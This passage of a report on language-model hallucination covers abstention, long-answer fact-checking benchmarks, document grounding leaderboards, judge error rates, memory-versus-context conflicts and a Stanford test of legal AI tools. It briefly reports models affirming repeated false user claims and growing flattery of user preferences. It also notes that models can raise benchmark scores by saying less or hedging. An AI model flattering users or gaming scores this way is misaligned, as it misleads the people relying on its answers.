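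The low error rates of late 2026 are a more serious challenge to their conjecture. Gemini 4 Carbon, at its high reasoning setting, answers 58% of AA-Omniscience questions correctly and only about 4.6% wrongly. How well it discriminates depends on what it would have scored if it had answered everything. Suppose a model keeps a share $r$ of the right answers it could have given and a share $w$ of the wrong ones. If we treat its choice to answer or abstain as a confidence score with two levels, then

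$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r - w}{2}.$$

In OpenAI's guessing experiment, when GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it still gave 73% of the right answers it gave when told to guess, and 27% of the wrong ones. These rates imply an AUROC of about 0.73, which is within the range for older models.

Carbon's published accuracy and hallucination rate don't show how accurate it would be if told to guess, so the table includes three possible values. The highest, 79%, is the accuracy of Claude Fable 5.2, the best of any model that Artificial Analysis has tested on this benchmark.

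| Carbon's accuracy if it answered everything | AUROC of its choice to answer | Right answers it withholds | Share of withheld answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.93 | 3% | 5% |
| 70% | 0.84 | 17% | 32% |
| 79% | 0.76 | 27% | 56% |

A low error rate can therefore reflect excellent discrimination, or ordinary discrimination in a model that could answer many questions correctly but withholds many of those answers. But even in the last row, Carbon loses 27% of its right answers in getting its errors below 5%, about half the 52% that the simulation predicts at an AUROC of 0.71. That prediction is too pessimistic for the best current models, unless Carbon could answer considerably more questions correctly than the most accurate model on the benchmark.

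The claim that progress has come mostly from added knowledge also looks weaker. On the same version of the test, Gemini 4 Argon gave far fewer wrong answers than Gemini 3 Pro and slightly fewer right ones. Assuming Argon would get no more than Gemini 3 Pro's 54% right if it answered every question, its AUROC would be about 0.88, above the range for older models. Both Gemini 4 models still make some errors and leave many questions unanswered, which is consistent with the conjecture that perfect separation is impossible.

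Carbon's score when told to guess would also show whether it should hedge more. A score of 60% would mean that nearly all the answers Carbon withholds are wrong, so "I don't know" is the better reply. If the score is 79%, more than half of those answers are right, and many users would be better off seeing them with a hedge.

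## Long free-form answers and conversations

A chatbot's briefing on a drug may contain dozens of separate claims. Suppose it makes 40, and each has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 40 are true is

$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45.$$

A model that gets only 2% of its claims wrong puts at least one error in more than half its briefings. For 95% of briefings to be error-free, each claim would need about a 99.87% chance of being true.

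Errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two drugs with similar names can get a whole paragraph wrong. If one briefing in every ten contained eight errors and the other nine contained none, the error rate per claim would still be 2%, but far more of the briefings would be safe to use than if the errors were spread out. The rate also gives a wrong dose the same weight as the wrong founding year for the manufacturer.

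### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most long answers are partly right, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't much use. FActScore, which Sewon Min, Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023 and applied to biographies, scores the separate claims instead. It works in three steps:

1. Split the text into atomic claims, each stating one fact. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won three Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about where she was born, one about when, and one about the prizes.
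2. Look up each claim in a reference source, such as Wikipedia.
3. Calculate the share of claims that the source supports. Curie won two Nobel Prizes, so the third claim fails and the score is 67%.

LongFact, a 2024 set of questions that call for long answers, came with a checker called SAFE that uses web searches instead of a fixed source. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE uses a language model to extract the claims from an answer. For each claim, the model writes five search queries in turn, taking account of earlier results, and then decides whether the results support the claim.

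LongFact has become easy for good models. The GPT-5 family can reach a hallucination rate of about 1% on it without searching the web. Fan and colleagues point out that tests of this kind tend to cover well-documented topics. Even at 1%, an answer with 40 independent claims would contain at least one error about a third of the time.

SAFE is also weaker on harder material because it reads only the snippets Google returns, not the full pages. It may reject a true claim if the support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one if a snippet is ambiguous.

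Checkers that rely on a language model's memory can mistake recent papers for invented ones. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested how well language models spot invented citations, and every model wrongly flagged far more real papers from 2024 and 2025 than from 2021 to 2023. The models also caught more of the recent fakes, but only because they flagged nearly all recent references.

### Scoring well by saying little

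Precision is the share of claims that are right, and a model can raise it by writing less. Suppose one model makes 5 claims about a drug, all of them right, and another makes 40, of which 38 are right. The first has a precision of 100% and the second 95%, but most readers would prefer the second. A model can also raise its precision by sticking to famous facts or by being vague, such as writing "in the nineteenth century" where the reader wanted a year.

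LongFact's makers therefore combined precision with recall, a measure of completeness. They set a target number of facts, $K$, and defined recall as the number of supported claims divided by $K$, up to a maximum of 1. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two. If an answer makes $n$ claims and the search results support $S$ of them, with $S$ no larger than $K$, the score simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{K+n}.$$

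With $K = 40$, the short answer scores 0.22 and the long one 0.95.

The two measures encourage different behaviour when a model is unsure of a claim. Adding a claim raises expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. A model at 95% precision would therefore lower its expected precision by including a claim that is 90% likely to be true. Under $F_1@K$, while the answer is short of the target, adding a claim helps if its probability of being true is more than half the current score. A model with a score of 0.95 would therefore gain by adding a claim that is only 48% likely to be true.

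Neither threshold depends on how much harm the error would do. Any supported fact also counts towards the recall target, so a briefing with 40 trivial facts about a drug's manufacturer would count as complete even if it never mentioned the side effects.

### Cited answers in law, medicine, research and coding

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One asks about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer, and another asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular protocol. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The prompts tell the model to cite a source inline for each factual claim.

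Outside coding, the checker extracts claims that come with a citation and searches for the sources in up to five rounds, opening full web pages and PDFs when necessary. It then judges whether the reference exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. If either test fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model gave the correct details for the paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, SimpleQA questions must have answers that don't change over time.

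HalluHard comes closer to measuring whether a model is faithful to the sources it chose, so these rates are not rates of factual error. Under the instructions for legal answers, a wrong page number fails the reference and partial support fails the content, which means a true claim can count as a hallucination. A false claim can also pass if the model accurately reports a mistaken source.

Coding answers often have no citations, so the checker looks for invented packages, functions and arguments, and fails the whole answer if it finds even one. The averages in the table combine these per-answer rates with per-claim rates from the other three fields.

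| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5, although its coding answers got slightly worse. If each cited claim has an independent 30% chance of being wrong, an answer with only five cited claims has a 17% chance of getting them all right.

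These models date from late 2025. Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking was 11 points better than GPT-5-thinking, which came out four months earlier and averaged 64.8% (lower is better). Larger models within a family also do better. GPT-5-nano averaged 85.1%, and the full-size GPT-5 averaged 71.8%.

Search eliminates a larger share of faulty references than of claims that the cited source doesn't support. On research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5, and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. Some of the remaining errors occurred because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

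Fan and colleagues suspect that the cause is how often information is repeated on the web. A paper's title appears in many places, while a detail from its fourth page may appear only in the paper. This fits Kalai and Vempala's account of facts that appear only once in the training text.

More reasoning had mixed effects. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed near 45% at every setting, while the number of different references in its sampled claims rose from 734 to 1,073, and a longer answer with the same error rate contains more errors.

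HalluHard doesn't measure completeness. The checker samples up to five claims from each answer, which Fan and colleagues say makes models comparable even when their answers differ greatly in length. This stops long answers from dominating the average, but a model that wrote only its five safest claims would still score better than one that added 35 riskier ones. The instructions for extracting legal claims also exclude hedged claims, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by hedging whatever it doubts. Readers may well be better off with the hedges, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they match the model's actual uncertainty.

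The checker makes mistakes too. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours checking some 120 claims from ten research answers, and they agreed on whether the source supported the claim 92.5% of the time. HalluHard's checker matched their consensus on 87.9% of claims and SAFE matched it on 81.8%, a difference of about seven claims. A checker that disagrees with people on one claim in eight can distinguish a model error rate of 30% from one of 60%, but it couldn't confirm a rate of 1% on material this hard.

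### Abstaining within a long answer

Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things to find out when the models would abstain. One was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another was about which gallery represents an artwork that doesn't exist. The researchers compared invented items with obscure real ones in two fields, art and research papers. In these fields, models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to guess about an obscure real artwork because training leaves some trace of it, but no consistent trace of an invented one.

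The models also abstained much more on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. If a model lacks the one fact that a short question is about, it has nothing else to write. In an essay, it can always write something else, so the gap is less obvious to developers and readers. A model that is cautious on short questions, as Gemini 4 Carbon is on AA-Omniscience, may therefore not be as cautious in reports.

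### How early errors carry into later turns

In HalluHard's three fields with citations, the hallucination rate rose as the conversation went on. A model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes, and Fan and colleagues think it starts to build on them. They often saw a model repeat the same faulty citation. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references from its first answers, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

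Repeated citations are the easiest carried-over errors to count, but an early error can also cause new ones without being repeated itself. If the first answer puts a drug in the wrong class, a follow-up answer about the drug's interactions may contain ten new claims that are all false because of that mistake.

The simulated user may account for some of the increase. In the legal conversations, it is instructed to ask specific follow-up questions, which are more likely to reach obscure material. Replaying the same follow-ups after correcting the first answer would help separate the effect of the questions from the effect of earlier errors. In coding, where conversations tend to narrow from "build X" to "fix this function", the rate fell over the three answers. Fan and colleagues think a narrower task gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up.

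Users also introduce errors into conversations. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which a user repeatedly told seven models something false, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, 0.08% to 12.3% of replies affirmed the false claim. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting it, so a single question would not have revealed the weakness.

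### Which weaknesses have faded

All these figures go out of date quickly. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. By then a newer model may behave quite differently.

In *The shelf life of LLM findings* (2026), Stanford researchers Queen and Zou retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models and compared the effect it predicted for September 2026 with the one in the original paper. They classified a finding as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained.

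| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Inventing citations, miscounting letters, abandoning right answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinations in niche fields, invented package names |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preferences |

Most of the findings had expired or weakened within 15 months of publication. A Russian news report by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, puts the average life of an effect at about 16 months. Models stopped overthinking simple arithmetic six weeks after researchers described the behavior, while one racial stereotype lasted more than three years.

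In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews and tried to find every work it cited. They found that 55% of the references were fake. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that these rarely invent a reference, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, reads their data as showing that the best models' rate of fake references is at or close to zero.

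This is strong evidence that invented references are not a permanent property of language models. It is also consistent with Kalai and Vempala's theory, because their bound does not require a model to invent books and articles.

HalluHard's much higher rates are compatible with this result. Its models are older, half of its research questions come from papers with few citations, and it checks more than whether a cited work exists. More importantly, most of its failures are cases where a real source doesn't support what the model attributes to it, which Walters and Wilder's test doesn't cover. Queen and Zou's classification is also consistent with this, since it lists hallucinations in niche fields as weakened but not expired. HalluHard's percentages are probably out of date for the best models of December 2026. The gap between how often models name a source correctly and how often they report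 its contents correctly is likely to last longer.

Better models also don't remove the errors older models have already left behind. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. Someone who checks a reference only by looking for it in other papers may now find it there even though it is fake. Invented citations have also reached court filings.

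### A standard for free-form reports

A more useful standard for long reports is to apply the confidence threshold from short questions to each claim separately. Requiring every report to be free of errors would rule out nearly all of them, and a target for average accuracy across claims would ignore which claims matter. If leaving out a claim neither helps nor harms the reader, the error penalty $L$ is $h/b$, where $h$ is the harm the claim does when it is wrong and $b$ is the good it does when it is right.

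In a briefing on a drug, the dose has a very large $h$. The model should state it only after checking it against the full text of a reliable source, since HalluHard shows that a correct reference is poor evidence for the claim attached to it. If the reader didn't ask when the manufacturer was founded, a wrong date would do little harm, but the right one would do almost no good. The threshold is therefore high for the date too, and a model that isn't sure of it should leave it out.

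Flags suit claims that are useful but uncertain and that the reader has the time and means to check, such as a possible reason why a trial failed. A faithful hedge lowers $h$, because a reader who knows the explanation is tentative can check it before relying on it.

Leaving a claim out is sometimes harmful. If a model suspects a dangerous interaction between two drugs but can't confirm it, a briefing that omits it will suggest that there isn't one. The model should write that it suspects an interaction but couldn't confirm it. Claims that later answers will depend on, such as the class a drug belongs to, also need a higher confidence threshold than their immediate effect would justify. When the model finds an error in an earlier answer, it should correct it openly so that neither the user nor the model continues to rely on it.

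Suppose that 5 of the 40 claims in a briefing are critical, and that checking them carefully raises the chance that each is true from 98% to 99.8%. If errors are independent, the chance that all five are right rises from 90% to 99%. But only 49% of briefings would be free of errors, and average accuracy per claim would rise from 98.0% to 98.2%, which a developer comparing two models on a leaderboard could easily dismiss as noise.

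## Summaries and answers drawn from a supplied document

A model that receives a document can answer questions about facts it never learned in training. Someone who wants a summary of a contract supplies the text directly. With a larger collection, such as a company's internal policies, the system has to find the relevant pages before it can answer from them, a method engineers call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

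### From a collection of documents to a cited answer

Suppose an employee asks an internal assistant how much parental leave she can take. A typical system answers in five steps, each of which can go wrong.

1. The system splits the firm's documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A bad split can separate a rule from its exception, leaving "20 weeks of leave" in one passage and "12 weeks for staff in their first year" in the next.
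2. It searches for the passages closest to the question. A program turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Many systems also match keywords. The search may return the wrong passage, such as one about sick leave, or an outdated one from the 2023 handbook.
3. It puts the best few passages into the model's prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. If the right passage ranks sixth and the system passes on five, the model never receives it.
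4. The model writes an answer. It may misread a passage, turning "up to 20 weeks" into "20 weeks", or add something from memory, such as a legal right that the handbook doesn't mention.
5. It attaches a citation to each claim. The citation may lead to a real page that doesn't support the claim, which was the main kind of failure in HalluHard.

If a firm's search returns the outdated 2023 edition of its handbook, a better language model won't fix the answer. The firm has to delete that edition or make the search rank the current one higher.

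Irrelevant passages can also cause errors. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a model that can name the director of *The Dark Knight*, but not when a passage about medieval poetry comes before the question. It cites a 2024 study in which six models disregarded the answer they had learned in over 60% of such cases, whether or not the added text was relevant. A poor search can therefore make a system's answers less accurate than they would be with no search.

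### Every claim must follow from the source

For systems like these, developers usually use the narrower requirement that every claim in the answer follow from the source, instead of requiring truth about the world. A paraphrase or a simple sum can meet this requirement, but a true statement that the source doesn't support can't.

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, exempt sentences that make no factual claim, such as "Enjoy your fruit!"

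This standard is much easier to check than truth. The evidence is a fixed text that the system already has, and two people who disagree about a claim can look at the same sentence. A program can also compare the answer with the source before the user sees the answer. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a service that does this. A developer sends it a draft answer, a list of facts and a threshold for citing them.

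Eliminating factual error is a more reasonable goal here than when a model answers from memory. If a model's parameters don't contain the right birthday, more reasoning won't recover it. But a system that has added an unsupported sentence to a summary can find and delete it, and the summary loses only material the user didn't ask for.

Readers catch fewer of these errors than they could, because someone who asks for a summary of an 80-page contract usually wants to avoid reading it. Links from each claim to the exact sentence in the document help, since readers can then check a claim in seconds.

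The standard also doesn't cover omissions. If a medical report describes a drug's benefits and a serious risk, a summary that mentions only the benefits can be faithful in every sentence and still mislead a patient.

### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding tests whether long answers stay within a supplied document. It has 1,719 prompts, 860 of them public and 859 kept private to make it harder for developers to train on the test. Each prompt combines a document of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words), a request written by a person, and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average about 2,500 tokens and cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. One request is for the outcomes of a French hospital's study of pregnancies in women over 40.

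The annotators avoided requests that require creativity, expertise or mathematics, so the test mostly measures whether a model can find, combine and restate information from the supplied document.

If answers were scored only on whether the document supports them, a model could score well by writing almost nothing. Asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, it could reply that the company faced challenges that affected revenue, which the financial report supports but which is useless to the reader. Other language models, acting as judges, therefore first decide whether the answer addresses the request. They then check that every claim either has support in the prompt or needs none, and a single unsupported claim fails the whole answer. In the first version, failing the unhelpful answers lowered models' scores by 1% to 5%.

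Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, kept the prompts but replaced the judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 now each grade every answer, and the score is the average of their pass rates, with unhelpful answers counted as failures. The paper also includes the test in a wider suite, alongside tests of answering from memory, using a search engine and describing images. The table gives some of the percentages from December 2025.

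| Model | Supplied document | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 30.6 | 73.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 74.8 |

More knowledgeable models were not consistently more faithful to supplied documents in these results. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the memory questions was 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its score on supplied documents was 5 points lower. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fewer than half as many memory questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro and was about equally faithful. A firm that only needs summaries of its own documents may not need the most knowledgeable model.

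By March 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with a score of 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Almost one in four of its answers failed, even though the supplied document contained all the evidence. The test scores whole answers, so the failure rate per claim is much lower.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, has ranked models by how often their summaries add unsupported material. By late 2025 the leading models all scored about equally well on its original set of 1,000 articles, so it introduced a harder set of more than 7,700. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long and cover fields such as law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. About half are complex. One article, from the technical manual for an electronic device, explains which pins determine how the device starts up.

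The prompt tells the model to summarise using only the passage, to draw no inferences, to stay within 20% of the original length, and to decline with a set sentence if the text is unreadable or insufficient. HHEM, Vectara's own hallucination detector, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The published rate is the share of completed summaries that HHEM marks as hallucinated. Declining to summarize an article doesn't raise a model's rate, so Vectara also reports how often each model answers. Its launch chart of the 25 best models left out any that completed fewer than 95% of the summaries.

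At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. The newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were consistently higher on complex articles and tended to rise with article length.

All the models with high rates in that list can reason at length before answering. Their rates may be high because they draw more conclusions from the text, which the prompt forbids even when the conclusions are sound. But reasoning can't fully explain the high rates, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and had the best FACTS Grounding score in December 2025.

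Vectara describes hallucination as generating "factually incorrect information", but its test measures whether a summary is faithful to the article. The test would penalize a model for correcting an error in the article but not for repeating it. The 3.3% is the share of summaries, written under strict instructions, that one program classified as unfaithful.

### How often the judges are wrong

Both leaderboards rely on automatic judges because people can't read thousands of long documents for every new model. Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Based on their published percentages, 252 of the answers were grounded and 68 weren't, and the judges performed as follows. The first three judges come from the original version of the test and the last two from the current one.

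| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught, of 68 | Grounded answers wrongly failed, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 81% of the answers, more than either of the current judges, because it passed nearly everything and most of the answers were good. Cheng and colleagues instead chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded answers. The new judges catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

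These false alarms limit how high a model can score. If the judges made mistakes at the same rates on a model whose answers were all grounded, Gemini 2.5 Flash would pass 83% of them and GPT-5 would pass 73%, for an average score of 78%. GPT-5.2's 76% is close to that ceiling. By the same calculation, a model with no grounded answers would still score 42%. But o3 scored only 36%, so the judges' error rates, or the share of unhelpful answers, must differ between models, and the 78% is not a reliable basis for converting scores into true rates. Even so, the false alarms mean that the test can't show whether the best models still have a serious problem.

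The judges are no better as a safety filter. If a developer had used GPT-5 to screen those 320 answers and withheld every one it failed, the share of ungrounded answers among those released would have fallen from 21% to 11%, but the developer would also have withheld 27% of the good answers. Checking each sentence and rewriting the doubtful ones would discard less good material, but the checker would still miss errors. People can check faithfulness to a document fairly reliably, and automatic checks are not yet as reliable.

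Judges can also favour their own output. Jacovi and colleagues used judges from three companies in the first version of FACTS Grounding because they found that models rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The current version has one judge from Google, one from OpenAI and none from Anthropic. If the preference extends to other models from the same company, Claude is at a slight disadvantage, but not nearly enough to explain the 12-point gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

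Vectara's detector has had trouble with difficult summaries. *FaithBench* (2025) collected summaries by 10 models that popular detectors disagreed about, and had human experts label them. Most detectors were right only about half the time. These summaries were chosen for their difficulty, so that figure isn't the error rate on ordinary summaries, but such errors could affect a comparison between two good models that differ by a percentage point.

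*EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports that detectors trained for the task, including HHEM, performed poorly on the same data. The poster's alternative is to show a language model several summaries of the same article, with the errors people found in them, before asking it to judge a new summary. This method's judgments matched human judgments much more often. However, it needs human labels for each article, which would be expensive for a set of 7,700 articles.

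### What models do when a document contradicts their memory

Neither leaderboard is designed to test what happens when the document is wrong. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) repeats a three-way division of knowledge conflicts. A document can contradict what the model learned in training, two documents can contradict each other, or the model's own memory can be inconsistent, so that it answers differently when a user rephrases the question.

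When a single document contradicts a model's memory, the model usually follows the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that four of the five models it tested did so about 94% to 100% of the time, and that their certainty in their own answers made little difference. The paper also cites a 2024 result in which models given fluent passages written to contradict their memory followed the passage 96% of the time. Cruder fakes, made by only swapping one name for another, were less plausible. A well-written document containing a false claim is therefore likely to produce a false answer, even from a model that would have answered correctly without it.

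Other experiments found more resistance. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that need different amounts of knowledge. On every task that needed any knowledge, models did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned, and they relied more on memory when the passage was implausible. Conflicting text also lowered their performance on tasks where they should have ignored it and answered from memory.

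Mohsin and colleagues likewise report that models rely on memory for well-known facts and follow the text when they are less sure. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect of certainty in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, but that paper's experiments presented one source and didn't prompt the model to recall its own answer first. How strongly a model follows a document seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

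Mohsin and colleagues note that even a small change in the order of the passages can determine whether the model follows the document or its memory. An employee could then get a different answer about her leave because the search engine returned the same two pages in a different order, and she couldn't tell this from the reply.

Developers would like to control whether a model follows the supplied document or its own memory. Researchers have found parts of models, called attention heads, that seem to promote one or the other. But according to *Memory vs. Context*, later work showed that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict between the two sources changes slightly, so adjusting a single head isn't a dependable way to make a model follow either one.

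### Following the source, correcting it or reporting the conflict

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) sorts existing methods for handling conflicts between a document and the model's memory into those that favour the document, those that favour the memory to resist misinformation, and those that show the user both answers.

| Situation | Follow the source | Correct it from memory | Report the conflict |
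|---|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong and the model knows better | False answer | True answer that the reader can't trace to the source | Reader sees both answers |
| The source is right and the model's memory is wrong | True answer | False answer | Reader sees both answers |
| Two sources disagree | Depends on which one the model favours | Depends on what the model remembers | Reader sees which document gives which answer |
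| The source is silent | No answer | Answer from memory, right or wrong | Reader learns that the source is silent, and may get a labelled guess |

Letting a model correct its source document improves accuracy only for facts that the model recalls extremely reliably. Suppose a set of documents is right on 98% of points and a model's memory on 90%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 claims, there will be 18 where the document is wrong and the memory right, and 98 where the document is right and the memory wrong. A model that always followed its memory would fix 18 errors and introduce 98. For facts that it gets right 99.9% of the time, it would fix about 20 and introduce about one. The policy therefore requires a model to distinguish its most reliable memories from the rest, and the evidence suggests that many models can't do this reliably.

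If a document is newer than the model's training data and disagrees with the model's memory, the facts may well have changed, and the document deserves more trust. If the document is old, the model's memory may be more current. In the earlier example, the company's 2023 report names Ruiz as chief executive, but a model trained on text from 2026 has probably learned about Lee.

The right policy depends on the request. If a user asks for a summary of the 2023 report, the model should give Ruiz's name, as the report does. If the user asks who runs the company, they need to know about Lee, so the model should give both names, attribute Ruiz to the report, and say that Lee comes from its own knowledge. The user can then check the name on the company's website before writing to anyone.

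Reporting every conflict would be tiresome, though. In the example with 1,000 claims, the model would report at least 116 conflicts, and the document would be right in 98 of them. It makes more sense to report a conflict only if the model is confident and the point matters to the reader. A wrong dose in a hospital's guidelines deserves a warning even if the model is only fairly sure of the correct one, because checking takes a minute and the mistake could injure a patient.

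FACTS Grounding discourages such warnings. Jacovi and colleagues specify that a model must not bring in outside knowledge, even when that knowledge conflicts with the document, so a summary that added a correct note about Lee should fail. The rule is sensible for measuring faithfulness, but a developer who trained a model only to raise this score would teach it to pass on errors without flagging them. A test could instead require the model to put its own knowledge in a separate, labelled note, and could then score that note for truth.

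When two documents disagree, the organisation that owns them can often decide in advance which one applies. An employer can mark the 2026 handbook as replacing the 2023 one and keep the old edition out of the search. No such rule exists for two medical trials with different results, and a summary that reported only one of them would mislead even if every sentence had a correct citation.

### When the documents don't contain the answer

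The two leaderboards barely test what a model does when the document doesn't contain the answer. FACTS Grounding uses requests that can be answered from the document, and Vectara asks only for summaries. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* covers this gap with 204 questions that use very long inputs and ask for a figure missing from the target document. The score measures how well a model avoids inventing evidence for the figure.

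In August 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%, GLM-5.1 87.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but it ran as an agent, so the comparison is uneven. These results suggest that current models can avoid inventing a missing figure, though a buyer can't assume that a particular model will.

Searching more widely doesn't remove the need to abstain because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, search leaves some questions unanswerable. The search test in the FACTS suite gives each model the same search engine and 1,884 questions that are hard to answer without one, such as the month in which a European regulator granted a drug a particular status. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% correctly, declined 4.4% and got about 12% wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 declined 16.9% and got about 10% wrong.

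The headline FACTS score averages accuracy figures, so it still rewards guessing on these questions. But Cheng and colleagues also publish how often each model declined to answer and how accurate it was on the questions it attempted.

A useful refusal should also make clear which passages the system read. If it has read five passages and none of them mentions parental leave, the handbook may still have a rule on a page the search missed. The system should tell the employee that it didn't find a rule in those passages, link to them and suggest whom to ask. It shouldn't say that the company has no parental leave policy, because that would be a new factual claim that nothing it retrieved supports.

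## Legal research tools that search before they answer

Legal research is a hard test for systems that search before they answer, because a judge and an opposing lawyer may read the result. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American market. Between October 2023 and January 2024 they launched three AI products that search the companies' own legal collections and answer from what they find.

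The companies advertised the search step as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, wrote that its CoCounsel assistant "does not make up facts". Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, said in a podcast interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". If these claims are wrong, lawyers and their clients bear most of the consequences.

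### The Stanford test

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, first released as a preprint in 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the evaluation, so that they couldn't later select the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice papers. Another 70 concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

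Lawyers need citations as well as answers, so Magesh and colleagues count a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cites a source that doesn't support the claim or doesn't apply. A true statement about same-sex marriage that cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is therefore a hallucination. Refusals and correct statements without citations count as incomplete instead. This definition is stricter than requiring faithfulness to a source, because a tool that accurately reports an overruled case still fails. LexisNexis's promise was much narrower. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could satisfy it by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*, because the case is real.

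The last column of the table gives hallucinated responses as a share of those that were not incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

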